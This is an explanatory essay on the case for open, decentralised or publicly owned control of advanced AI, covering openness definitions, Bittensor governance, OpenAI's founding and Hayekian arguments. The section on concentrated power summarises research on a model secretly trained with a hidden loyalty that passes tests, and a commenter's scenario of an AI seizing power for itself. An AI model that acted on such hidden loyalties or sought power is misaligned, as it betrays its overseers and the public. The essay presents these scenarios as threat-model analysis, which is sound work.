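# Arguments for open, decentralised or commonly owned control of advanced AI

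## What it means to distribute control of AI

Proposals to distribute control of artificial intelligence (AI) aim to give many people or institutions powers that a few companies now hold. Those companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build most of the frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. They choose what the models learn, who may use them and on what terms, and they keep most of the revenue. Some critics want them to publish their models so that anyone can run a copy. Others want to build AI on networks that have no owner, or to bring it wholly or partly into public ownership.

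Much of the argument is about future systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all of them. Whoever controlled such a system could gain a great deal of economic and political power, and many advocates of distribution have that prospect in mind. The practical disputes, though, are about existing models and how companies make and sell them.

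### How a model is made, and who decides

A present-day AI model consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, and engineers call the strength of each connection a weight. A training procedure shows the model billions or trillions of examples and automatically adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model and alter it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages, and who makes the decisions varies somewhat from stage to stage.

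Building an AI model starts with data. Developers and the data workers they hire gather text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and label some of what remains. The developer chooses what to include, within any limits set by copyright and privacy law. The next stage, pre-training, gives the model its general knowledge and needs the most compute (the chips and processing time used to train and run AI). It occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so very few organisations can make these choices. Some of them rent their chips, which gives the supplier leverage, and a government that restricts compute can decide who trains a large model.

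Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. The developer shows the model examples of good answers and rewards the outputs it wants, which determines what the model will refuse and how it handles contested questions. This takes far less compute than pre-training, so a small organisation that has the weights can redo it as it likes. Those without the weights can use a cheaper method called distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation also works on closed models, so even if a company keeps its weights private, anyone who can query its model can still copy some of its capability.

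The last three stages turn the model into a product. Developers add a chat window, web access and filters, then release the system, then monitor its use and issue updates. Disputes about openness concentrate on the release stage. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, or it can publish the weights for download. It can correct or withdraw a hosted model at any time, but it cannot recall published weights. Outsiders see little of how companies make these decisions, especially for models used only internally.

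Events in June 2026 showed how much access to a model depends on who hosts it. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign staff, and to comply it had to disable both models for every customer. The company disputed the grounds for the order, saying that the technique for bypassing safeguards that it had been able to review exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June. By then the government had let more than 100 selected US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*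 (2026).

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and in February the administration barred all federal agencies from using the company's products, according to Mother Jones' *Trump blocks foreigners from using Anthropic's latest AI tech* (2026). Both the company and the state could restrict use of the models, and customers had no part in either decision. If customers had held the weights on their own machines, their copies would have kept working.

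### Four rights

People who favour spreading control often say that they want to "democratise" AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, separated four things that speakers mean by the word: wider use, wider participation in development, wider sharing of profits, and wider influence over governance. Restated as rights over a given model, they come to this:

- the right to use it, that is, to send it requests and get answers, free or for a fee;
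- the right to copy and change it, which means holding the weights, running them on one's own machines, retraining them and passing on the result;
- the right to decide how it is developed, including what data goes in, what behaviour to train, which tests to require, and whether to release the model at all;
- the right to receive its income, through fees, profits or a rising share price.

A person can hold any of these without the others. Someone who pays for a chatbot subscription can use the model but do nothing else with it. An investor with non-voting shares gets income but has no say in decisions.

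Spreading one right more widely can also restrict another. If the public gains real influence over AI development and then votes to restrict access to a dangerous capability, more people share in the decisions but fewer can use or copy the technology. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which somebody could use to design chemical weapons. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from having the tool itself. A designated user could run it under controls while everyone in need received the medicines.

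Seger and colleagues conclude that the right to decide takes precedence, because the other three are good only so far as the people affected want them. This is persuasive where a democratic body represents the people affected. But existing legislatures have authority only within their borders, as the paper concedes, and a published model can be used beyond them. Seger and colleagues also assume that access is for a public to grant, which anyone who regards running software as an individual liberty will deny.

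The paper makes the related point, which advocates of open release tend to overlook, that releasing a model's weights spreads control from then on but does not make the release itself a shared decision. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, justified publishing its model by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world", but one company made the decision to publish for everybody.

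### Degrees of openness

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, distinguished technical information, such as papers, data and source code, from strategic information, such as a laboratory's goals and forecasts, and argued that developers could share some and withhold others. One suggestion was to publish the code that specifies a system's goals and withhold the code that enables it to achieve them. Krakovna's list does not name model weights, which are now the main object of dispute.

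Developers today differ in how openly they release AI models. At the closed end, only a few developers may know that a model exists. In between, a company may host the model and sell access, give the weights to approved researchers, or let anyone download the weights while withholding other components. At the open end, it publishes everything. The intermediate positions can be hard to maintain, because a leak can only make a model more open. In 2023 Meta limited the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved applicants, and about a week later somebody leaked them to the public.

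Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer publishes the data and training code. This spreads the right to use the model and much of the right to copy and change it, subject to the licence. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, sets a stricter standard for open-source AI. Its *Open Source AI Definition* requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must therefore publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build something substantially equivalent. The final 2024 version kept these three requirements (InfoQ, 2024), which match what Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* describes as a consensus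 on the key parts of an AI system.

As a compromise, the definition lets a developer withhold data that it cannot lawfully share, such as patient records, if it describes that data in detail. Some people in the open-source community object that nobody can fully reproduce or inspect a model without all of its data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* replies that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and shut it out of fields like medicine. Even with this compromise, the models that passed when volunteers tried out the definition were mostly modest research systems, such as Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profits. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok failed, although their developers had published the weights.

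Open source gives outsiders the full right to copy and change a model, because they can rebuild it as well as adjust it. For a frontier model, the right to rebuild is mostly formal, since few people have the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes. But further training often costs much less than creating a model, so small firms can build a business on it, according to a 2024 essay from Chatham House, a London policy institute. The models they start from can be quite strong, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only some months. Neither open weights nor open source gives these firms a vote on the developer's next model or a share of its revenue.

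### Four arrangements compared

The remaining terms concern who is in charge. In decentralised AI, many independent parties train, run or govern the system, and no single owner is in charge. Its backers hope above all to spread decisions and income. Publicly owned AI belongs to a state or public body, which holds the rights to decisions and income on behalf of citizens. Common ownership is broader. A public or a defined community, such as the members of a cooperative, owns the AI and shares the income, the decisions or both. A public option is a model that public institutions build and run alongside private ones, usually so that more people can use AI. The four arrangements below divide these rights unevenly.

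| Arrangement | Use | Copy and change | Decide development | Receive income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable model | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone, within the licence | The original developer; each holder for their own copy | Whoever sells services built on it |
| Token-governed network (Bittensor) | Depends on each part of the network | Depends on what each contributor publishes | Three keyholders at a foundation | Contributors and token holders, largely by stake |
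| Public shareholding in a private lab | Customers, on the company's terms | The company | The company, unless the public's shares carry enough votes | The public, in proportion to its stake |
| Model built by public institutions | Whomever the institution admits; anyone, if it publishes the weights | Anyone, if it publishes the weights | Officials, funders and researchers | Usually little to share; taxpayers bear the cost |

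The gap between aim and practice is widest at Bittensor, a network that runs on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly) and pays contributors in a tradable token called TAO. The network consists of "subnets", each a marketplace for one kind of AI work. "Miners" do the work, such as answering prompts, and "validators" score it. Miners receive 41% of each new issue of tokens, validators 41% and the subnet's creator 18%. By design, a validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, meaning the tokens that it or its backers have committed, so wealthier participants have more influence.

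*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) measured how concentrated stake and rewards were in the Bittensor network, using data from 121,567 wallets across all 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake but received only about 24% of the rewards. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake. Miners' earnings correlated more strongly with their stake than with the quality scores for their work. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, a decentralised-AI company, and their data end the day before an upgrade that changed how the network values its subnets. Wallet figures also don't show exactly how stake is divided among people, because one owner can have several wallets and one validator's wallet may hold the tokens of many backers.

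Power over the rules is even more concentrated. In December 2024, Bittensor's documentation page *Governance* described a transition from foundation control to community ownership, with a "Senate" of leading validators voting on proposals. By mid-2026 the developers had removed the Senate. The page now states that there is no voting on the network, and that changes to the protocol go through three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation. Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated in August 2026, sets out a replacement that was not yet in operation. It would have at most 32 voters, drawn from large stakeholders and the owners of highly valued subnets, and proposals that passed the three keyholders would take effect unless a majority of those voters objected. Central control does have its uses, since a network with nobody in charge has no one to halt it in an emergency. The survey *SoK* (2024)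 recounts that the team temporarily halted all transactions after an attack through third-party software.

By contrast, a public shareholding can spread income to millions of people while leaving all other decisions to the company. Whether the public gains a say depends on the size of the stake and the votes attached. US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a version in a bill. Companies can also spread income without issuing shares. Under the "Windfall Clause", which Seger and colleagues discuss, a company would bind itself to give away part of its profits in any year when they exceeded a large fraction of world output, for example 1%. That is more than a trillion dollars at the present size of the world economy, so the clause would apply only to extreme profits.

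Public institutions have also built models, including Switzerland's Apertus. The start-up Hugging Face coordinated an earlier project, BLOOM, with French government funding. More than 1,000 volunteers took part, and the resulting model worked in 46 languages. Participation and access were both unusually wide, though the Open Source Initiative's volunteers judged that BLOOM would need different legal terms to meet their definition. However, the general public influences such a project only through the governments and institutions that pay for it, and that influence can be weak. The order against Fable and Mythos also came from an elected government, and Anthropic complained that the government had followed no transparent statutory process.

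### Who wants control distributed

Most arguments for distribution come from four groups. Libertarians put individual liberty and voluntary exchange first and distrust central planners, public or private. Transhumanists want technology to extend human abilities, and those who favour openness do not want a few gatekeepers to decide who benefits. Decentralists, many of them from cryptography and blockchain development, want systems that work without a central authority. The left objects to corporate ownership itself and to the power it gives companies over workers and the public. All four think it dangerous for a few companies to control advanced AI. They disagree about whether control should go to individuals, each free to run and alter a copy, or to a collective that decides for its members and shares the proceeds. Libertarians, decentralists and the transhumanists who favour openness mostly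 prefer individual control, so they care most about use and copying. The left mostly wants to share decisions and income, and often doubts that free copies change much while a few companies own the compute. The camps overlap, and the Chatham House essay, for example, asks for both open-source AI and public investment.

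## The argument from concentrated power

The fear that these four camps share rests on an argument with five steps:

1. Building the most capable AI costs so much that only a few developers can do it.
2. Advanced AI gives whoever controls it great economic, political and military power.
3. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, and advanced AI could do the work of all of them.
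4. So the few people who control advanced AI could escape every check on their power, perhaps permanently.
5. So societies should spread control of advanced AI more widely.

Step 5 follows from step 4 only if spreading control would reduce the danger, and would do so better than the alternatives. Advocates often leave this premise out. Someone can accept the first four steps and still prefer to leave development with a few tightly regulated companies.

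### OpenAI's founding case

One of the best-known versions of the argument came from OpenAI, which began in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges and the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) called for AI to be "an extension of individual human wills", encouraged its researchers to publish their work and promised to share any patents. Musk and Altman had concluded that many independent AI systems would be safer than a few under large corporations, because the systems could keep one another in check. According to Greenspun's *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (2023), Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

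Altman told Levy that most people are good and together restrain the few who are not, and that many AIs would probably restrain the occasional bad one in the same way. But if there were only one AI, far more powerful than anything else, nothing could counteract it if it went wrong, he argued. This reasoning assumes that defence is roughly as easy as attack, because a well-meaning majority is not much help if one attacker can do irreparable harm before anyone responds.

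OpenAI's founders were more guarded than the slogan suggests. The company's website now gives the aim as AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the launch-day text, which ended "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording the next day. The founders also didn't plan to share decisions about AI as widely as its use. In a June 2015 email, Altman proposed to Musk that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world, with five people, including the two of them, deciding what that meant when it wasn't obvious.

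### Alexander's reply

*Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015), a widely read reply published six days after the launch, describes AI development as a race between Dr. Good, who tests a system until it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope is that the best researchers all join Dr. Good and build a lead. But if Dr. Good then publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the testing, so the least careful developer sets the pace for everyone.

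Alexander's conclusion depends on two conditions. The first is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it too quickly for a balance of rival systems to form. The second is that AI is hard to control. If designers can't make a very capable system do what they intend, it matters little who owns it. Alexander grants that OpenAI's plan makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy.

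He also doubted that the danger OpenAI feared was serious. Competitors had outmanoeuvred Microsoft when it looked set to dominate computing, and governments break up companies that grow too strong. He argued that a company could therefore overpower the US government only if its AI improved too fast for the government to react, and in that case publishing the research would offer the same capability to anyone malicious. Open release would therefore be useful only where the threat was mild. But this argument leaves out people who already run the government or supply the AI it depends on, who could seize power without a sudden leap in capability.

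Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing, so the danger was large, secret projects. He was right about the computing, but he and Alexander were arguing about published research and code. Publishing weights is different because it spares everyone else the cost of training.

Since 2015, AI progress has looked more like a gradual takeoff than a sudden one. Models have improved step by step, and several companies have stayed close in capability. But the problem of controlling advanced AI is still unsolved, and AI that speeds up AI research could still produce a sudden jump. That is roughly why Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, judged the short-term effects of openness mostly good and the longer-term ones complex.

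Another critic argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI had done harm simply by becoming a credible competitor to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In the critic's view, DeepMind was more dangerous in a race than on its own, and OpenAI made it easier for more rivals to join by publishing its results.

### What scale did to the plan

OpenAI gave up much of its original plan because of cost. In early 2016 its research director, Ilya Sutskever, thought that progress depended mainly on ideas and that massive computer clusters "play a less important role", according to an email that OpenAI later published. By early 2017 the founders had worked out that AGI would take vast amounts of compute and billions of dollars a year. The non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI (2024). In late 2017 the founders decided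 to create a for-profit company. Musk wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. The founders couldn't agree on terms, and Musk left in February 2018.

OpenAI published this history in response to a lawsuit from Musk and chose which emails to include, but one of them shows how early the founders' idea of openness had narrowed. Three weeks after the launch, a correspondent sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to "start being less open" as OpenAI came closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that OpenAI need not share the science. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

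OpenAI now keeps its strongest models on its own servers. In 2024 it cited its free service, which hundreds of millions of people used, as evidence that it was sharing the benefits of AI. Free access lets more people use AI but does little about concentrated power, because whoever hosts a model can withdraw it, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026.

The first step of the argument has held up well, since few organisations can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one system. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, says that seven technology giants (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) and a handful of others, such as Oracle and Palantir, control leading AI research. Some of these companies train frontier models and others mostly supply chips, data centres or money, but a developer without its own chips depends on the suppliers.

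Scale favours a few developers, though not necessarily one. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, a second developer can enter, take half the market and still cover its costs. Competition may also produce enough innovation to make up for the duplicated effort, and antitrust law discourages monopoly.

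The scale of advanced AI also makes control of it harder to spread. Even if a developer publishes the weights of today's model, the next training run will be controlled by whoever can afford it. In *All Watched Over* (2026), an AI safety researcher compares today's AI with the mainframes of the 1960s, which were also huge, expensive and closely tied to the military. Californian hobbyists could bring computing to ordinary people in the 1970s because computers were becoming smaller and cheaper. AI models have instead improved by getting bigger and using ever larger data centres.

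### How control of AI becomes power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that labour receives about 60% of US GDP, a share that has barely changed in a century. If AI did most of the work people are now paid for, much of that income would go to the owners of AI, who could spend it on lobbying and more compute. Governments could use the same systems for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

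However, this depends on how far a model's owner is ahead of its rivals, not just on having a capable model. A company whose rivals have equally good models can't charge much more than they do, and an army gains little from AI that its opponents also have. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody else can resist the leader. Forethought takes seriously the possibility that one project could gain such a lead by automating AI research, since better AI would then build better AI. But it thinks outside oversight and compulsory sharing could make this very unlikely if governments implemented them well.

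The second step also assumes that the AI obeys its owner. Alexander joked that we should celebrate if an evil genius controlled the first superintelligence, because it was more likely that nobody would control it. People who share that view worry less about which company controls a superintelligence than about whether any company should build one.

### Rulers who no longer need people

The third step distinguishes AI most from earlier sources of concentrated wealth. Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that states serve their citizens partly because the states need them. Citizens vote, pay taxes, staff the civil service and fight. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave states a reason to fund schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people in its security forces, and they can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising. States that live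 off oil revenue, known as rentier states, give some idea of what happens when that need weakens. They depend less on taxing their citizens, can buy the loyalty of elites and the military, and tend to be less responsive to everyone else.

Tom Davidson and co-authors, in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), consider how a small group could exploit this abruptly. They describe three routes:

- A head of state or other leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to that leader personally. Nobody remains in the chain of command who might refuse an illegal order.
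- Someone at a developer secretly trains a model to serve a particular person. The model behaves normally in tests, governments and armies adopt it widely, and it later acts for its hidden master. If AI systems help to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
- A few people keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, hacking or weapons development, with no one else able to match them.

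Spreading control counters some of these dangers better than others. It directly counters exclusive access, because other people would have systems capable enough to help them resist. It helps somewhat against secret loyalties, because more independent experts could examine a published model, though they might also miss a well-hidden loyalty. It may do nothing against a leader who automates the army, or may even make matters worse. Anthropic could refuse some military uses of its models because it controlled access to them, but a government that has downloaded a comparable model has no supplier who can refuse.

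A commenter on the coup research argued that anyone who attempts such a coup must trust the AI to carry it out, and can't easily have people supervise it at the same time. If the AI has aims of its own, it would have a very good opportunity to seize power for itself. This makes a successful human dictatorship somewhat less likely, but either outcome leaves everyone else powerless.

Kulveit and colleagues worry about a slower process that needs no plot. A company that lets AI make decisions faster and more cheaply outcompetes one that insists on human approval, and a state that automates its administration and defence gains on one that does not. Each replacement of people with AI is reasonable on its own, but as they add up, wages shrink as a share of the economy, consumers have relatively less to spend, and governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits. Elections may continue while officials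 depend on AI to draft and interpret laws. People could end up rich but with little influence or, in the worse outcome, unable to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that if the state responded by taxing AI and paying everyone an income, citizens would depend on a government that no longer needed them. This is a problem for any proposal to share AI's income without sharing decision-making.

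Advocates of distribution often cite work of this kind, which supports the claim that AI could remove the need for human cooperation but gives little support to their remedy. In this account, the harm comes from competition, because whoever holds back loses to someone who does not, and it can happen without any ruler hoarding the technology. Adding more independent developers and users could increase that pressure, while a few companies under one regulator might find it easier to agree on limits. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest developing AI delegates that could represent people's interests at the speed at which AI-run institutions work. Wider access would help here, because people would have more reason to trust a delegate they controlled.

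### Whether it would last

Jedlička objects that accounts like this treat technology as something that merely happens to society. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But people act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause the run that ruins it, and fear of being replaced by AI could likewise set off strikes, new political movements or bans long before the replacement is complete. He uses the term "social singularity" for a rupture in social life caused by the mere expectation of very powerful AI.

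This is a good reason to doubt any smooth forecast, but it is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask why people would not notice and coordinate. They argue that strikes, protests and refusals work only while somebody needs the people who take part, and that companies would use their growing wealth to resist limits. Timing therefore matters a great deal, because workers and soldiers have leverage today and could use it to secure protections they could not win once AI had replaced them. Jedlička's objection is also weaker when applied to a coup, which can succeed before any opposition organises.

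The decline of England's landed aristocracy is another reason to doubt that control of AI would be permanent. The aristocracy was in a very strong position when the Industrial Revolution began, but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Kulveit and colleagues cite this example, from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, as a warning that owning capital may not keep people in charge during rapid change. The example also suggests that whoever controls the first powerful AI might lose out to newcomers, though a ruler with an automated army could perhaps suppress them as the aristocracy could not. Permanent control is possible, but the argument doesn't show that it is likely.

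### One Western project or several

Some people think the best response to these dangers is to merge Western AGI development into a single project, probably one close to the US government. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies could handle advanced AI, compared that plan with leaving several projects in place, looking at the effects on racing, security and power.

A single project would reduce racing among Western companies, and racing gives developers a reason to neglect safety. Regulation might also reduce racing somewhat, and competition can improve safety, since rivals scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western compute could lengthen the US lead, letting the country slow down when AI became dangerous. But China might centralise in response, try harder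 to steal the model, or blockade Taiwan. If the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, it might also find it politically difficult to pause.

A single AI project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them, but it would also be a more valuable target and attract more serious attacks, sooner. A government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies.

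A merger would more clearly concentrate power. It would remove competitors who have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, end the commercial pressure to sell the best systems to outsiders, and tie the project closely to one government. The designers of a single project could try to compensate, for example by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, but such policies would be easier to reverse than the need to compete. Mainly because of this effect on power, Forethought concludes that centralisation is probably harmful overall, though it stresses how uncertain it is. It also thinks that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than the number of projects.

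The conclusion could change if a single project were the only way to keep model weights secure, if regulation failed to curb racing among companies, or if China lacked the compute to keep up. It also depends on how one weighs the risk of tyranny against the risk of losing control over AI. The analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its designers did not intend, below 10%. A reader who thought such a catastrophe much more likely might accept more concentration of power for even a modest reduction in that risk.

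Advocates of openness can sometimes use Forethought's case against merging Western AGI projects, but that case supports having several projects, which the West already has. An argument that three or four companies are safer than one doesn't show that millions of holders would be safer still. Forethought's proposal for sharing weights is quite limited. The leading developer would have to sell other AGI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms) used for its best model. That would keep rivals close behind without giving the public anything directly.

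### Regulating a few developers instead

The strongest alternative to spreading control is to leave development with a few companies and constrain them. The law would limit what they may build and for whom. Outside evaluators would test the models and inspect how the companies use them, and internal rules would stop any one executive from directing the most capable systems alone. A developer could still withdraw a dangerous model, and a regulator can watch five companies far more closely than thousands of independent users.

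Companies currently obey governments, as Anthropic did when the US government ordered it to cut off foreign users. But that order also showed that a government can itself need restraining, and a regulator who answers to the president can't restrain it.

Regulation would be enough only if evaluators had access to the models that companies use internally, because someone planning to seize power would have no reason to release the best one. Evaluators would need to examine the training process as well as the finished model, since a model with a secret loyalty might pass every test of its behaviour. They would also need protection from dismissal by the people who direct the most powerful systems. And AI in the army and civil service would have to follow the law even against its own commander, which would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers and officials now provide.

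All this would have to be in place before anyone gained a commanding lead. Forethought asks what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks once it had huge amounts of power, and has seen no convincing answer. Courts rely on officials to enforce their rulings, so the third step of the argument applies to the law as much as to other checks. The law would hold only if somebody outside the project could still resist the project, whether rival developers or a legislature and courts with capable AI of their own. Regulation therefore works only if capability is distributed to some extent, though much less than it would be under open release.

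*All Watched Over* warns that safety rules could themselves entrench the power of a few. If only the government and a few laboratories may use advanced AI, a temporary precaution could become permanent central control. Closed models face growing restrictions, the US is falling behind on open-weight AI, and the few parties that can afford frontier systems might capture all the economic value those systems create. The paper argues that the loss of liberty was not worth it in the McCarthy era or when Edward Snowden worked at the National Security Agency, even though there really were Soviet spies and the agency really was pursuing terrorists.

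The comparison is fair as a warning about governments, but a published model, unlike a Soviet spy, can be downloaded and copied. A government can lift a restriction it mistakenly placed on a harmless model, but a developer can't undo the release of a dangerous one. The essay's better point is that if the companies and officials who benefit from a restriction also decide when to lift it, they have a strong incentive to keep judging it necessary.

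## Libertarian premises: dispersed knowledge, voluntary exchange and individual rights

Libertarians object to central control even when the people in charge are well-meaning, because they think nobody could know enough to direct everyone else well. They also hold that adults should be free to trade and to use their own property as they like, as long as they respect other people's property. Many arguments for open AI start from these premises. But the premises may support a company's right to keep control of its models without giving it any reason to share that control.

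### What a planner cannot know

Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) came late in a long dispute among economists about socialism. Ludwig von Mises had argued that planners without market prices couldn't tell which uses of steel or labour were worthwhile. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had replied that a well-informed planning board could direct the economy efficiently by setting prices itself. Hayek answered that no board could be so well informed, because the facts it would need exist only as scattered and often contradictory fragments in the minds of separate people. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and someone else knows of a machine standing idle. Statistics can't convey this knowledge to a central office, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in place or quality, and those differences may be decisive. Since the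 facts also change from day to day, Hayek concluded that decisions have to rest with the person on the spot.

That person sees only a small part of the economy, though, and relies on prices to coordinate with everyone else. Suppose that a source of tin dries up, or that somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way, the price rises, users of tin economise, and producers of substitutes expand. Hardly any of them know what happened, but they can tell from the price that tin has become scarcer, which is all they need to know.

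Hayek accepted that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but his argument is about local, practical knowledge. He also called monopoly a "halfway house" between competition and central planning, and said that few people like it when they see it.

### One model for everybody

A company that trains one model for hundreds of millions of people is in a position somewhat like the planning board's. In post-training, developers commonly ask people to rate the model's answers, train a second "reward" model to predict those ratings, and adjust the main model until it scores well. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined what this averaging leaves out, using PRISM, a dataset of people's stated preferences about chatbots. Nearly everyone wanted chatbots to be truthful, but people had different ideas of what makes something true, and they openly disagreed about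 guardrails and about how humanlike a chatbot should be. A single reward model therefore serves some users better than others, and minority views tend to disappear. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) adds that a model trained this way can't detect when generally reasonable behaviour becomes harmful in a particular community or relationship.

Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* draws the libertarian conclusion that designers should serve people whose purposes they can't know in advance by leaving knowledge with individuals and letting them experiment, copy what works and abandon what doesn't.

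This is a good argument against giving everyone the same model, but a company could address much of it without giving up control. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* itself suggests that providers personalise their outputs. Hayek's allowance for experts also applies to running a huge training cluster, which depends mostly on technical knowledge that a few laboratories might well hold better than anyone else. His argument supports the right to use and adapt a model much more than it supports a popular vote on how to pre-train the next one.

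The analogy also lacks an equivalent of the price system. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, argues that ethical knowledge inside software companies is as scattered as Hayek's economic knowledge, but that no mechanism like prices brings it together. A programmer may know that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it but see only a technical trade-off, while the managers who know how vulnerable the users are don't know about the delay. The same problem would affect a world of many AI models. A subscription fee is one price for a bundle of behaviours, so a developer who loses a customer doesn't learn which behaviour was at fault, and someone harmed by another person's use of a model isn't a customer. Decentralisation would use local knowledge, but nothing guarantees that the results would fit together as they do in the tin market.

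### Could AI do the planner's job?

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that advanced AI weakens Hayek's case because it can turn local know-how into data that a company can copy and send elsewhere, and because it can process far more of that data than any human manager.

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Each party puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning a neighbourhood's tastes, and tries harder if ownership secures a larger share of the benefit. Let λ be the factor by which the payoff to extra effort rises when headquarters runs both cafés together. Let α be the share of the ordinary payoff that a manager could still get without headquarters. Central ownership is then sure to produce more if

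λ > 1 + 3α.

If managers could get 20% of the payoff alone, coordination would have to raise the payoff by more than 60% to guarantee that central ownership is better. Central ownership can sometimes be better below this threshold too. In Hayek's world, managers can't hand over what they know, so a café is useless to headquarters without its manager. The gain from running both cafés together then disappears, and local ownership is better. Once AI has captured the managers' knowledge, the threshold applies again.

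The second change concerns scale. If there are *N* cafés and headquarters can keep track of only *K* of them, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and the same 20%, central control is worthwhile only if λ is above about 2.4 when headquarters can follow 50 cafés, or about 1.2 when it can follow all 100. AI raises *K*, so central control is worthwhile in more cases.

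As early evidence, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how Mrs. Fields Cookies used software in the 1980s to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to call in extra staff. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers decided what each store stocked. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of US retail sales and jobs fell from about half to a third. These trends fit the theory, but they predate modern AI and surely have other causes.

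AI might also spread knowledge from headquarters to local operators. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper, Goldfarb points out that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge, about marketing or supply chains for example, sits at headquarters, while the local routines are already written down in a manual. A restaurant owner with good AI could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Goldfarb thinks open models would help by adding competition. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that headquarters' knowledge could spread outwards, but expect the need for coordination to favour central control where local decisions depend heavily on one another.

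The model also describes firms rather than whole economies. Walmart can plan centrally because it buys and sells in markets that it didn't plan. Hayek made the same observation about large factories, which rely on the market for roof tiles and stationery.

His present-day followers Boettke and Giguère argue in *Markets and Machines* that prices come into being only when people bargain over things they own, so a planner who abolished the bargaining would have no prices for an algorithm to collect. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of the Walkman. Sony's surveys consistently indicated that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record. Its co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979, and people found they wanted it. Better data about consumers in 1978 would not have revealed a preference that the product helped to create.

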